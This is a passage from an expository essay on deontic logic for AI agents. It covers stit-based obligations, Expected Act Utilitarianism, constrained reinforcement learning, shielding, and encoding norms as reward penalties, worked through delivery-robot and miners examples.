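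Goble shows that if each standard is transitive and complete, the core "ought" follows standard deontic logic, while the indefinite "ought" follows the logic P. If every standard requires something, then no standard requires its opposite. This can fail when the standards themselves leave some outcomes unranked against each other, because a single standard may then have conflicting requirements. Both senses of "ought" then follow P.

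Keeping the standards separate has a drawback when a good compromise exists. Suppose the roadworks end and all four outcomes are available again. The council requires the robot to take the road, and the hospital requires it to be on time. In the indefinite sense, the robot ought to take the road and ought to be on time, but it is not true that it ought to do both, because neither authority requires both. In the core sense, it has neither obligation. Merging is clearly better here, because (a) satisfies both authorities completely and the merged ranking makes it the only permitted outcome.

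When no compromise exists, the merged ranking has a gap, but it doesn't show whether two authorities disagree or a designer never compared the outcomes. If nobody has compared them, treating the gap as a free choice seems reasonable, at least until someone does. If the council and the hospital disagree, a robot that takes the pavement has violated one of the council's norms, and the council may be owed an explanation or a fine. Recording the trip as permitted would hide that violation. It therefore makes sense to choose trips using the merged ranking and keep the separate rankings for recording violations.

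Standards can also have an order of priority. Goble counts B as at least as obligatory as A if, for every standard that requires A, some standard of equal or higher priority requires B. If the council has priority over the hospital, taking the road is more obligatory than taking the pavement. A late delivery by road still violates the hospital's requirement, but the designer now has a reason to send the robot by road.

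Without a priority, the robot needs another way to choose. If the designer lets it choose by reward, as it can when outcomes tie, it compares 5 for (b) with 9 for (c) and takes the pavement. The hospital's view then prevails every time, although nobody has decided that it should count for more than the council's.

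## How do norms about outcomes become norms about actions under uncertainty?

So far the delivery robot could bring about whichever outcome it chose. Most agents can only choose an action and then see which outcome follows. If such an agent takes the action found in the best outcomes, it can still end up with a very bad outcome.

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) illustrates this with a puzzle from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, but all the water will then go into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown.

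| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 |
| block B | 0 | 10 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers clearly ought to block neither shaft. But in the best outcomes all ten miners survive, which happens only if the rescuers block a shaft. Blocking a shaft is therefore obligatory under the ranking definition. Choosing a different definition of "best" doesn't help, because the outcomes are finite in number and all comparable, so the four rules from the previous section agree.

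An objectivist would say that the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, but don't know which one that is. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this kind of "ought" is no use to someone deciding what to do. The objectivist might suggest doing whatever is probably best in light of all the facts, but the rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft isn't best in that sense.

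The suggestion also fails for a driver approaching a blind junction on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is probably best, but the driver still ought to slow down. Allan Gibbard attributes this to how bad the bad outcome is, and Kolodny and MacFarlane agree. If the hazard were a puddle, speeding might be fine, even with the same probabilities and the same order of outcomes from best to worst. A ranking of outcomes therefore isn't enough to determine what the driver ought to do.

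Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to let the ranking depend on what people know. Leaving both shafts open ranks above blocking A for rescuers who don't know where the miners are, but below it for rescuers who know the miners are in A. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests calculating such a ranking by giving each outcome the expected value of the action the agent takes in it. If the two shafts are equally likely, every outcome in which the rescuers block a shaft gets a value of 5, even if all ten miners survive, and every outcome in which they block neither gets 9. Under this ranking, the original definition makes it obligatory to block neither. Philosophers continue to propose alternatives, such as the one in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025).

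The drawback is that factual detachment fails in a new way. "If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A" is true, and the miners may in fact be in A, but it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane show that the inference is safe once the rescuers know where the miners are. The compromise described earlier allowed detachment whenever the condition was settled. The miners' location is settled, since nothing can change it, but detachment still gives the wrong answer. An agent with limited information must also know that the condition holds before it can detach the obligation.

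Kolodny and MacFarlane also consider a requirement that an agent ought to bring about an outcome only if it can choose that outcome, meaning that it knows of a specific action that would guarantee it. The rescuers know of no action that would guarantee saving all ten miners.

### What an action guarantees

The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed, gives a precise account of what an action guarantees. It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. The points where an agent may face a choice are called moments, and a history is one complete path through the tree. The actions available at a moment divide the histories that pass through it into non-overlapping groups. The agent selects a group by acting, and chance, other agents and the agent's later choices determine which history in that group comes about.

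An agent sees to it that A when A is true in every history in the group it has selected.

Suppose that traffic now decides whether the delivery robot's road trip is on time. At the depot, "take the road" is the group containing (a) and (b), and "take the pavement" is the group containing (c) and (d). By taking the road, the robot sees to it that it stays off the pavement. It does not see to it that it is on time, nor that it is late.

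The robot will decide between (c) and (d) only once it is on the pavement. Stit logic requires two histories to belong to the same action until they separate. So at the depot, the robot can't yet see to it that it takes the pavement and warns people.

This definition is called the Chellas stit. It has the odd consequence that every agent always sees to it that two and two make four. A variant called the deliberative stit avoids this by also requiring that A could have been false. Obligation logics often use the Chellas version because it is simpler.

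Stit logic also covers several agents who act at the same moment. It assumes that no agent's choice can rule out any choice by another. Two people can jointly see to it that a heavy box moves, even if neither could guarantee this alone.

### Actions that dominate others

John Horty used stit logic to define obligation by ranking actions instead of outcomes. He compares actions separately in each state, which is a combination of choices that the other agents might make at the same moment. One action weakly dominates another if, in every state, each history it allows is at least as good as each history the other allows. It strictly dominates the other if it weakly dominates it and, in at least one state, some history it allows is better than some history the other allows.

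For example, suppose a bus driver may be about to block the street. The main road is worth 9 to the robot if the street stays clear and 5 if it doesn't. A side lane is worth 8 if the street stays clear and 4 if it doesn't. The main road strictly dominates the lane because it is better in each state. It doesn't matter that the lane on a clear street (8) beats the main road on a blocked one (5), since the robot's choice doesn't affect what the driver does.

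Call an action undominated if no other action strictly dominates it. When there are finitely many actions, Horty's rule is that an agent ought to see to it that A if every undominated action guarantees A. Undominated actions correspond to the maximal outcomes of the previous section. Dominance usually leaves some pairs of actions unranked, because one action is often better than the other in one state and worse in another state.

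To apply this rule to the miners, we can suppose that they are still running and will pick a shaft just as the rescuers act. Blocking A saves one more miner than blocking neither if the miners pick A, but nine fewer if they pick B. Neither action dominates the other, and the same is true of every other pair. All three actions are therefore undominated, and the rescuers have no obligation to take any particular one.

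This improves on the original definition, which required the rescuers to gamble, but it still permits the gamble. It would do so even if there were a thousand miners and blocking neither shaft would still result in only one death.

The rule has the advantage of needing no probabilities. Its obligations also still hold under a more decisive rule. If a designer adopts any ranking of finitely many actions that places strictly dominating actions above the ones they dominate, the set of best actions can only shrink, so anything that all the original best actions guaranteed is still guaranteed.

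Some familiar decision rules fail this test. The maximin rule, for example, chooses the action whose worst result is best. Suppose a free coin toss pays $10 for heads and $5 for tails, and declining it pays $5. Tossing the coin strictly dominates declining, but the worst result is $5 either way, so maximin treats the two actions as equal.

Horty has a more general clause for cases where no action is best. An agent ought to see to it that A if, for every action K that doesn't guarantee A, there is another action K′ such that:

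- K′ strictly dominates K;
- K′ guarantees A;
- every action that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees A.

This resembles the Burgess-Boutilier-Lamarre rule, but it applies to actions. In a game where the player who names the largest whole number wins, no choice is best, but the clause still obliges each player to name a number above 1,000. But as with the robot on the endless square, it also obliges players to exceed every other number, which nobody can do.

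*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applied the dominance rule to self-driving cars. It expressed obligations from a published set of driving-safety rules in Horty's logic, found that some of them had undesirable consequences, and gave algorithms for checking whether a system has a given obligation.

### Ranking actions by expected value

Expected Act Utilitarianism, or EAU, adds probabilities to stit logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced it in 2022. Every history has a numerical value, and every step from one moment to the next has a probability given the agent's action. The value of an action K is:

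Q(K) = the sum, over each moment m′ that may follow K, of (probability of m′) × (highest Q of any action available at m′)

If no choices remain after K, Q(K) is the average value of the histories in K, weighted by their probabilities. An action is best if no available action has a higher Q. The agent ought to see to it that A if every best action guarantees A.

If the running miners are equally likely to pick either shaft, blocking A and blocking B each have an expected value of 5, while blocking neither has a value of 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If the probability that the miners pick A is above 0.9, blocking A has an expected value above 9 and becomes obligatory. Under maximin, the rescuers still ought to block neither.

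Because Q is a number, any two actions are comparable, so the gaps in Horty's ordering disappear. But the designer now has to supply numbers that the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine. Suppose a road trip carries a 10 per cent chance that the robot has to swerve onto the pavement without time to warn anyone, which is outcome (d). If (a) and (b) are worth 10, (c) 4 and (d) 0, the road trip is worth 9 and a pavement trip with a warning is worth 4, so the robot ought to take the road. If the designer values (c) at 9.5 instead, the ranking is the same, but the robot ought to drive on the pavement deliberately.

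Under uncertainty, an action guarantees very few outcomes, so the drone's obligation includes a probability. No policy can avoid the playground with a probability above 0.998, but the drone can guarantee the required probability of 0.75.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a small tree. At the first moment, the agent chooses between K1 and K2. K1 leads with certainty to a second moment, where the agent chooses between K3 and K4.

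| Moment | Action | Histories it allows | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | K1 | h1, h2, h3 | 7.0 |
| first | K2 | h4, h5 | 7.5 |
| second | K3 | h1 | 7.0 |
| second | K4 | h2, h3 | 6.8 |

K1 has a value of 7.0 because that is the higher of the two values available at the second moment. Statement A is true only in h1. Statement B is true in h4 and h5 but not in h1.

At the first moment, K2 is the only best action, and it guarantees B, so the agent ought to see to it that B. If the agent takes K1 anyway, K3 is the only best action at the second moment, so the agent then ought to see to it that A.

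If the value of h1 rises from 7 to 10, K3 is worth 10, and so is K1. K1 then replaces K2 as the best first action, and the agent is no longer obligated to see to it that B. The agent isn't obligated to see to it that A either. K1 is best only because it can lead to h1, but it also allows h2 and h3, where A is false, so it doesn't guarantee A. The calculation of K1's value assumes that the agent will choose well at the second moment, but the definition of a guarantee does not.

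### Obligations for a whole policy

To remove this mismatch, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a strategic "ought" in 2024, following an earlier idea of Horty's. A policy is best if it chooses a best action at every moment. The agent has a strategic obligation to see to it that A if A is true in every history that could occur under any best policy.

When h1 is worth 10, the best policy is to take K1 and then K3. This policy allows only the history h1, so the agent has a strategic obligation to see to it that A. When h1 is worth 7, the best policy starts with K2, and the agent has a strategic obligation to see to it that B.

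Both versions of EAU imply that, in the disputed case of the former partner's wedding, the guest ought to accept the invitation even if they would in fact behave badly. Suppose going and behaving well is worth 10, staying at home 5, and going and behaving badly 0. Accepting is worth 10, because Q is calculated on the assumption that the guest will make the best choice later.

A partly trained agent can be in the same position as this guest, because it may not make the best choice later. A designer could allow for this by calculating Q from the policy the agent will actually follow. Accepting would then be worth 0, and the guest ought to decline.

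Contrary-to-duty obligations fit naturally into a branching tree, because after a violation only the histories that contain it remain. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, a checkpoint next to the drone's starting point carries a high reward, so the drone ought to see to it that it reaches the checkpoint on its next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the wind instead pushes it north towards the playground, the drone ought to see to it that it returns to the start with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They tested this by forcing the drone north and checking its obligations from there.

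### Checking an obligation by computer

To apply EAU to a learned agent, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas unroll its MDP into a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a new moment, each possible run becomes a history, and the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. The Q of an action in the tree then matches its Q-value in the MDP. As Makarova and Abbas put the result, an agent has an obligation if the reward-maximising policy satisfies the obligation's content, and the agent fulfils the obligation by following such a policy.

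Everything therefore depends on which reward goes into the calculation. With the delivery robot's own reward, silent driving on the pavement would be obligatory.

The program that checks strategic obligations never has to build the tree. It takes an MDP and an obligation, and works in three steps:

1. It finds a reward-maximising policy by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.
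2. It deletes every action that the policy doesn't choose, which leaves a system with probabilities but no choices.
3. It uses Storm, an existing verification program, to check whether the content of the obligation holds in that system.

The checker assumes that only one policy is best, and if several tie, it picks one. This can produce false obligations. Suppose the values come from the norms, so that the delivery robot's punctual and late road trips tie. If the checker picks the punctual one, it will report that the robot ought to be on time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could be changed to require that every best policy satisfy the obligation. A designer who relies on ties to leave an agent some freedom would need that change.

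They tested the checker on cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. Their MDP, an approximation built from recorded runs of a random policy, had 50,000 states with 15 actions each and more than 3 million transitions. They wrote 20 formulas, such as "with probability at least 0.1, the pole always stays in the middle fifth of its range of angles".

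For the seven formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor. It took between 47 and 63 seconds to check whether the agent had any policy that would ensure the formula. Obligations were probably faster to check because fixing the policy leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions.

These times are practical for a designer who checks an agent before releasing it. But the answer describes the approximate MDP, so it is only as reliable as the recorded runs. The method also needs an explicit list of states and transitions. Nobody could write one for a language model whose state is all the text so far, so a designer would first have to find a much smaller model that still captures the behaviour in question.

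### What the agent doesn't know

The probabilities in EAU describe what may happen after an action. But in the original puzzle, the miners are already in a shaft when the rescuers choose. If that shaft is A, the miners are in A in every history that passes through that moment, so blocking A saves all ten in each of them. Under EAU the rescuers therefore ought to block A, which is the objectivist's answer. The version with running miners avoided this result by replacing the rescuers' ignorance of the miners' location with chance.

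*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) represents ignorance directly by adding beliefs to stit logic and interpreting them using probabilities. It bases obligations on the actions that maximise expected utility given those beliefs. The paper also reports that the logic has a sound and complete set of axioms and that a program can decide which formulas are valid.

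*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, May 2026) presents a more recent alternative, Deontic Action Model Logic, which combines a numerical value for each possible world with an existing logic of how actions change what agents know. The agent simulates each available action and averages the values of the worlds it would then consider possible, treating them as equally likely. It ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average. In the miners case, blocking either shaft averages 5 and blocking neither averages 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

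In Cignarale's logic, an obligation attaches to a named action, whereas in EAU it attaches to a result that the best actions guarantee. If two routes tie for best, Cignarale's logic makes each obligatory, even though the agent can't take both, while EAU requires only what the routes have in common. Cignarale accepts such conflicts as normal in deontic logic, but EAU's answer seems better because it leaves the agent free to choose either route.

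Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities, permissions and prohibitions to future work. One of the logic's axioms needs correcting. Under this axiom, an action is obligatory with the result "not p" exactly when the agent can perform the action and it is not obligatory with the result p. This fails for any available action that isn't best, because such an action isn't obligatory with either result. Requiring the action to be among the best fixes the axiom, but the published completeness proof uses the uncorrected version.

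A second example in the paper shows how one agent's knowledge can affect another's obligations. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug works almost every time unless the patient has a certain allergy, in which case it never works. The second works 40 per cent of the time either way. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so for her the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first.

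Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic and that the first drug will fail. If Bethany tells Alice, the first drug's expected value falls to 0 for Alice too, and Alice ought to give the second drug. In Cignarale's logic, Bethany therefore ought to tell her.

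## Can an obligation defined by optimality constrain a reward-maximising agent?

Under Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), an agent fulfils its strategic obligations by following a best policy. If the agent's own reward determines which policy is best, a reward-maximising agent fulfils every obligation it has, whatever it does to others.

The delivery robot's obligation is then to drive silently along the pavement. A fully trained robot complies, while a half-trained one that still occasionally warns people violates the obligation. If the operator changed the reward so that blocking doorways earned the most, blocking doorways would become obligatory. An agent can violate this kind of obligation only by maximising its reward badly, so the obligation describes the agent's optimal behaviour without restraining what it maximises.

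*Algorithmic Ethics* explains that in Horty's original logic all agents assign the same value to a history, so the best action may well leave the agent who has to perform it worse off. EAU keeps this definition of obligation but lets the value be the discounted sum of one agent's rewards. This changes little mathematically, since both are numbers attached to histories, but an agent's private reward can't count against its interests the way a shared value can.

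### Checking what a reward asks for

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) first proposed the logic as a way to find out which norms a reward already contains, not as a restraint. A designer might use it to check whether a car's reward permits it to put other people at risk to protect its passengers. Another designer might confirm that a nurse robot is obligated to help a patient eventually, and then discover that it is also obligated to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4.

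Knowing what to ask is difficult because even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 obligations. Most are trivial, such as one about a square that the agent could never reach. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a program that learns what a designer finds interesting. The designer scores ten random obligations from 0 to 100, then scores one suggestion in each of 20 rounds, and the program generates ten more from what it has learned. A model checker discards any formula that isn't an obligation of the agent.

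Four graduate students tried this on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. They rated how interesting the obligations were, giving the generated ones an average score of 66 and random ones 13. The pilot was small and didn't measure whether anyone found a mistake in a reward. The program still has a real use, but it would be just as useful if it called its results "consequences of the reward" instead of "obligations".

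### A second ranking for the norm

A norm can restrain the agent only if it is defined by a ranking separate from the agent's reward. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home care robot that has to make someone breakfast, help them shower and remind them to take medication. The robot's reward favours finishing quickly, while social expectations favour breakfast after the shower and medication after breakfast, except on fasting days.

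They distinguish an explicit reward, which encodes the job, from an implicit reward, which encodes the norm. The agent gives the implicit reward lexicographic priority: it considers only the policies that maximise that reward, then picks the one with the highest explicit reward. With the norms' ranking as its implicit reward, the delivery robot now chooses (a), which earns 8, over (d), which earns 10.

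But Makarova and Abbas never write down the implicit reward. The designer supplies a formula, such as "with probability at least 0.75, never enter the playground", and they assume that the policies satisfying it are the ones that maximise the implicit reward.

They concede that this leads to a circle. Obligations are supposed to follow from a ranking of histories, so something has to determine which histories rank highest. Step-by-step rewards may be unable to do this for some formulas. The designer then needs another criterion, and the obvious candidate is the formula itself. The formula would be obligatory because it holds in the best histories, and those histories would be best because the formula holds in them. The ranking then seems to play no part in determining the obligation, although stit logics of obligation are based on the premise that obligations come from utilities.

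For some formulas, the problem goes further, because no assignment of values to histories makes all and only the compliant policies optimal. Suppose a junction sends the robot left or right with equal probability, and on either street it can drive carefully or carelessly. The norm is to drive carefully with probability at least one half. Three of the robot's four policies comply: careful on both streets, careful only on the left, and careful only on the right. If these three have the same expected value, then driving carelessly on either street alone does not change the expected value. Driving carelessly on both must therefore have the same expected value too, although it violates the norm. So the designer would have to rank whole policies, with the compliant ones above the rest, which only restates the formula.

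None of this affects the method, because the algorithm uses only the formula and its main theorem does not depend on stit logic. If a drone avoids the playground with the required probability, the children are equally safe whether or not a ranking explains the norm. The problem is with the philosophical interpretation, in which betterness explains obligation. It has the same weakness as Anderson's definition, which explained obligation by a statement that some norm has been violated.

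A designer who wants to explain the norm can rank outcomes on independent grounds, such as how many people get hurt, and derive the norm from that ranking. Otherwise the norm is an input, which is a respectable position. Makarova and Abbas mention a stit logic by van Berkel and Lyon that has no utilities.

### Improving a policy without breaking the norm

Their algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method that starts with some policy and keeps replacing its actions with better ones. It handles norms of the form "with probability at least λ, reach a target while avoiding certain states on the way". It begins with a policy that complies, which it finds by maximising the probability of satisfying the norm. Then it visits the states in turn and does the following in each:

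1. It calculates the expected total reward of the current policy.
2. It finds the states where success is certain and those where success is impossible.
3. For the remaining states, it calculates the probability that the current policy succeeds from there, by solving a set of linear equations.
4. For each action available in the state it is visiting, it calculates the probability of success if the agent takes that action once and then follows the current policy.
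5. It keeps the actions whose probability is at least λ. If success is impossible from this state, it keeps them all.
6. It picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value or, with a small probability ε, a random one.
7. If ε is zero, it adopts the new action only if this increases the expected reward. Otherwise it adopts the action regardless.

The algorithm stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing. With ε at zero, the theorem guarantees a compliant policy that no single permitted change can improve. A policy that differs in several states might still be much better, which is why the algorithm allows random choices.

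Makarova and Abbas tested it on two small MDPs and found the true best compliant policies by trying every policy.

| MDP | Norm | Best compliant value | Value reached with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| four states | reach s3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| four states | reach s2 without passing s3, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| six states | reach s2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
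| six states | reach a goal without passing a hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a lower value |

In the first case, the value rose from 69.98 to 70.39 and then 71.05, while the probability of reaching s3 rose from 0.44 to 1. The norm and the reward happened to favour the same changes. The second norm rules out the policy worth 71.05, so an agent that complies loses about one point of value.

The six-state MDP models a robot on a grid. Makarova and Abbas ran the algorithm with the hazard norm 100 times for each of several values of ε. It did best at ε = 0.4, where it reached the best compliant policy in 42 runs. With smaller values, more runs got stuck at a local maximum, and larger values made the policy too unstable to settle. They state without proof that the algorithm eventually visits the best policy for any positive ε, but admit that this is little more than brute force. A success rate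 of 42 per cent is poor, since brute force is easy with only six states.

### Does the filter keep the right policies?

The norm sets a probability threshold for the whole trip, measured from the start. Step 5 is stricter because it applies the same threshold in every state from which success is possible. A policy can satisfy the norm by succeeding on most branches and giving up on a few, but the filter doesn't allow it to give up in any of those states.

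The first policy in the four-state experiment shows the mismatch. It reaches s3 from the start with probability 0.44, so it complies with the threshold of 0.4. From s2, however, it reaches s3 with probability zero, although another action there leads to s3 with certainty. The filter would therefore reject the policy's action in s2 even though the policy complies. This does no harm here, because the replacement also earns more.

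In the six-state MDP, the algorithm misses the best compliant policy when ε is zero. It starts with a policy worth 14.64, and changing the move in one state, s4, from east to west would produce the best compliant policy, worth 78.71. The algorithm instead changes the move in s1 and stops at 26.03. The filter is probably the reason. The best compliant policy reaches the target with probability 0.5 from the start, well above the required 0.3, but moving west in s4 earns more reward at the expense of any chance of reaching the target from there.

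The filter can also be too lenient, because step 4 tests a single departure from the current policy while step 7 makes the departure permanent. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step at its charging dock and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it leaves, it reaches the customer with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down. The norm requires it to reach the customer with probability at least 0.85.

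The starting policy is to leave at once, which complies with the norm and is worth 1. Waiting for one step and then leaving also succeeds with probability 0.9, so waiting passes the filter, and its Q-value is 1.9. The algorithm therefore makes waiting the robot's action at the dock, so the robot now waits at every step and never leaves. On the next pass, only leaving gets through the filter, but the algorithm rejects it at step 7 because it would reduce the value from 10 to 1. The algorithm then stops with a policy that violates the norm.

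The published proof wrongly assumes that an action that passes the filter keeps the policy compliant. A simple fix is to recalculate the probability of success from the start under the changed policy before accepting each change. This check also removes the excessive strictness. In the six-state run, it would let the algorithm switch s4 to west on the first pass and s1 back to south on the second, which gives the policy worth 78.71.

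Other researchers avoid a uniform threshold by giving the agent a record of how much of its obligation remains. They use shielding, which restricts an agent's choices during and after learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to each state in this way, for norms about avoiding bad states. The best safe policy is then the best policy in the enlarged model.

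*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to nested norms. When the agent acts, it assigns a required probability to each possible next state. The average of these, weighted by how likely each state is, must be at least the probability currently required of the agent. If that is 0.3, for example, the agent can assign 0.6 to one of two equally likely states and 0 to the other. The paper proves that the resulting policy is safe, even during training, and that no safe policy earns more reward.

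They tested the method in four environments, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states, which is a much larger test than one with six states. The norm required that, with probability at least 0.5 or 0.9, the agent always stay where it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding unsafe states forever. But their fragment of the logic covers only safety norms, so it can't express the requirement that a robot eventually reach its customer. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities that are relevant to safety.

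### Policies that randomise

Makarova and Abbas search only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. Some policy of this kind maximises reward when there is no constraint, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, give an example with two actions. The first is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The second reaches it more often but leads to an unsafe state 40 per cent of the time. If the norm requires safety with probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes the second action a quarter of the time, which makes the total risk exactly 10 per cent. Without randomisation, the agent would have to take the first action every time.

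For norms and goals about infinite runs, Wagner and colleagues prove that an agent can act optimally by picking at random between two fixed policies at the start, perhaps one safer and one more effective, and keeping to its choice. If the norm has to hold with probability 1, the agent doesn't need to randomise.

This is mathematically correct but odd as a norm. Engineers often set such thresholds from the failure rates of components, as Makarova and Abbas note, so a tolerance of 10 per cent may be meant to cover gusts of wind and worn motors. A reward-maximising agent will use whatever remains of that tolerance to take deliberate risks if they increase its expected reward. A designer who wants to excuse accidents but not deliberate risks has to state this in the norm.

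In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed a policy-gradient method, which suits policies with adjustable probabilities. It starts from a reference policy and modifies that policy until it meets the obligation. The gradient shows which small changes to the policy's parameters have the most effect, so the method can make many small adjustments instead of replacing one action at a time. They illustrated the method on small grid worlds.

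Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy always takes the pavement in silence, for a reward of 10, and the norm requires it to take the road with probability at least 0.75. Small gradient steps can raise that probability to 0.75 and stop there. If every road trip is on time and earns 8, the robot's expected reward is then 8.5. Starting from a trained policy preserves much of what the agent has learned. But gradient steps, too, can end at a local maximum, and they provide no direction where small changes to the policy don't affect the probability of compliance.

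### Norms that no policy can meet

No policy can keep the drone out of the playground with a probability above 0.998. If the designer requires 0.999, the constrained algorithm can't start, because it needs a compliant policy to improve. If the designer instead sets a fixed penalty for falling short of 0.999, every policy incurs it, so the norm has no effect on which policy is chosen. The drone then maximises reward by taking the shortest route, straight across the playground.

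Such a demand could never be an obligation in EAU. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that an agent can ensure whatever it ought to ensure, because its obligations are what its best available actions guarantee. The problem arises only when someone writes the formula by hand and leaves out the ranking.

Ranking policies by their probability of compliance still selects one that complies with probability 0.998. The agent can then maximise reward among any policies that tie for first place. Wagner and colleagues cite two groups, led by Voloshin and Shah, that study how to maximise reward among the policies most likely to satisfy a formula. However, exact ties may be rare, in which case reward would have little effect on which policy is chosen.

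*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) offers a compromise, a shield that blocks an action only if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a fixed allowance. If the safest action carries a risk of 0.002 and the allowance is 0.01, the agent may take any action with a risk of up to 0.012. The shield always leaves the safest action available, however dangerous the situation.

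A norm that was achievable at the start can also become impossible to satisfy partway through. Once the delivery robot is on the pavement, no action can make "never take the pavement" true of its trip. Makarova and Abbas's filter then keeps every action, on the grounds that the choice no longer matters. The robot stays silent because that earns the most reward, and it ends up in (d) although it could have warned people.

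Ranking policies by their probability of compliance doesn't help either, because that probability is now zero for all of them. The robot needs a ranking of the violations. If each violation carries its own penalty, (c) incurs a smaller penalty than (d), so a robot that minimises its expected penalty before it considers reward will warn people.

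## Can a reward function express the norm instead?

A norm with its own ranking and lexicographic priority over the reward needs special algorithms. Most learning algorithms accept only a single reward, so designers often try something simpler and subtract a penalty p for each violation. For the delivery robot, the totals are:

| Outcome | Violations | Reward with penalty p | p = 0.5 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
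|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) road, on time | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (b) road, late | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (c) pavement, with warning | 1 | 9 − p | 8.5 | 7 | 4 |
| (d) pavement, no warning | 2 | 10 − 2p | 9 | 6 | 0 |

If p is below 1, the silent pavement trip (d) still earns the most. At 1, (a), (c) and (d) all earn 8. Above 1, (a) earns the most, so the robot keeps to the road, and a robot already on the pavement will warn people because 9 − p is greater than 10 − 2p.

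A penalty that works on a normal day can fail when the options change. If roadworks rule out (a), a robot with p = 2 gets 5 for a late delivery by road and 7 for using the pavement with a warning, so it takes the pavement. It takes the road only if p is above 4, and the penalised reward then ranks all four outcomes in the same order as lexicographic priority does: (a), (b), (c), (d).

### How large the penalty has to be

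In a finite MDP, a large enough penalty p per violation always reproduces the norm's priority among deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many such policies, so let M be the largest difference in expected reward between any two of them, and let δ be the smallest nonzero difference in expected violations. Any p above M/δ is large enough. If one policy has fewer expected violations than another, the penalty gives it an advantage of at least pδ, which is more than the M that the other could gain in reward. If two policies have equal expected violations, the penalties cancel and the policy with the higher expected reward ranks higher.

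For the robot, M is 5 and δ is 1, so any penalty above 5 is large enough. The argument assumes that violations depend only on the current state and action, and that any discounting applies equally to violations and reward.

No single penalty works in every environment. First, rewards may have no upper limit. If a customer offers 1,000 extra points for a delivery by pavement, a penalty of 5 won't keep the robot off it. Second, δ can be arbitrarily small. Suppose another road saves a minute, which is worth 1 point, but the robot will have to swerve onto the pavement with probability ε. Lexicographic priority rules out this road whenever ε is above zero. A penalty of p rules it out only if pε is greater than 1, so a robot with a penalty of 1,000 takes the road whenever ε is below 0.001.

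The penalty may give the right answer here. Under lexicographic priority, the robot would make an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of touching the pavement, and few operators would want that. A penalty lets the designer set how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk. Lexicographic priority suits norms that the designer would refuse to compromise for any benefit.

### Norms that no reward expresses

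The robot's norms forbid particular actions, which are easy to penalise. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. Such a reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses the task if the total rewards are consistent with the designer's set or ordering. They proved that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

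The proof uses an agent with two states and the same two actions in each. The acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Suppose a robot shuttles between two depots and ought to charge at exactly one, because charging at both overloads the grid and charging at neither drains the battery.

The robot visits the depots in the same order whatever it does. Let x₁ be the discounted total it earns at the first depot if it charges there, and x₀ the total if it doesn't. Let y₁ and y₀ be the corresponding totals for the second depot.

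| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| charge only at the first depot | yes | x₁ + y₀ |
| charge only at the second depot | yes | x₀ + y₁ |
| charge at both | no | x₁ + y₁ |
| charge at neither | no | x₀ + y₀ |

The two acceptable totals add up to x₀ + x₁ + y₀ + y₁, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't each earn more than both unacceptable ones. The designer can't simply penalise charging, because whether it is a violation depends on what the robot does at the other depot.

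A weaker norm, "don't charge at both depots", leaves the robot free to choose among three acceptable policies, which no Markov reward can do. A small penalty for every charge ranks all three above the fourth, charging at both, but it also makes the robot prefer not to charge at all. Any Markov reward that makes the three tie makes the fourth tie with them too, as with the careful-driving norm at the junction.

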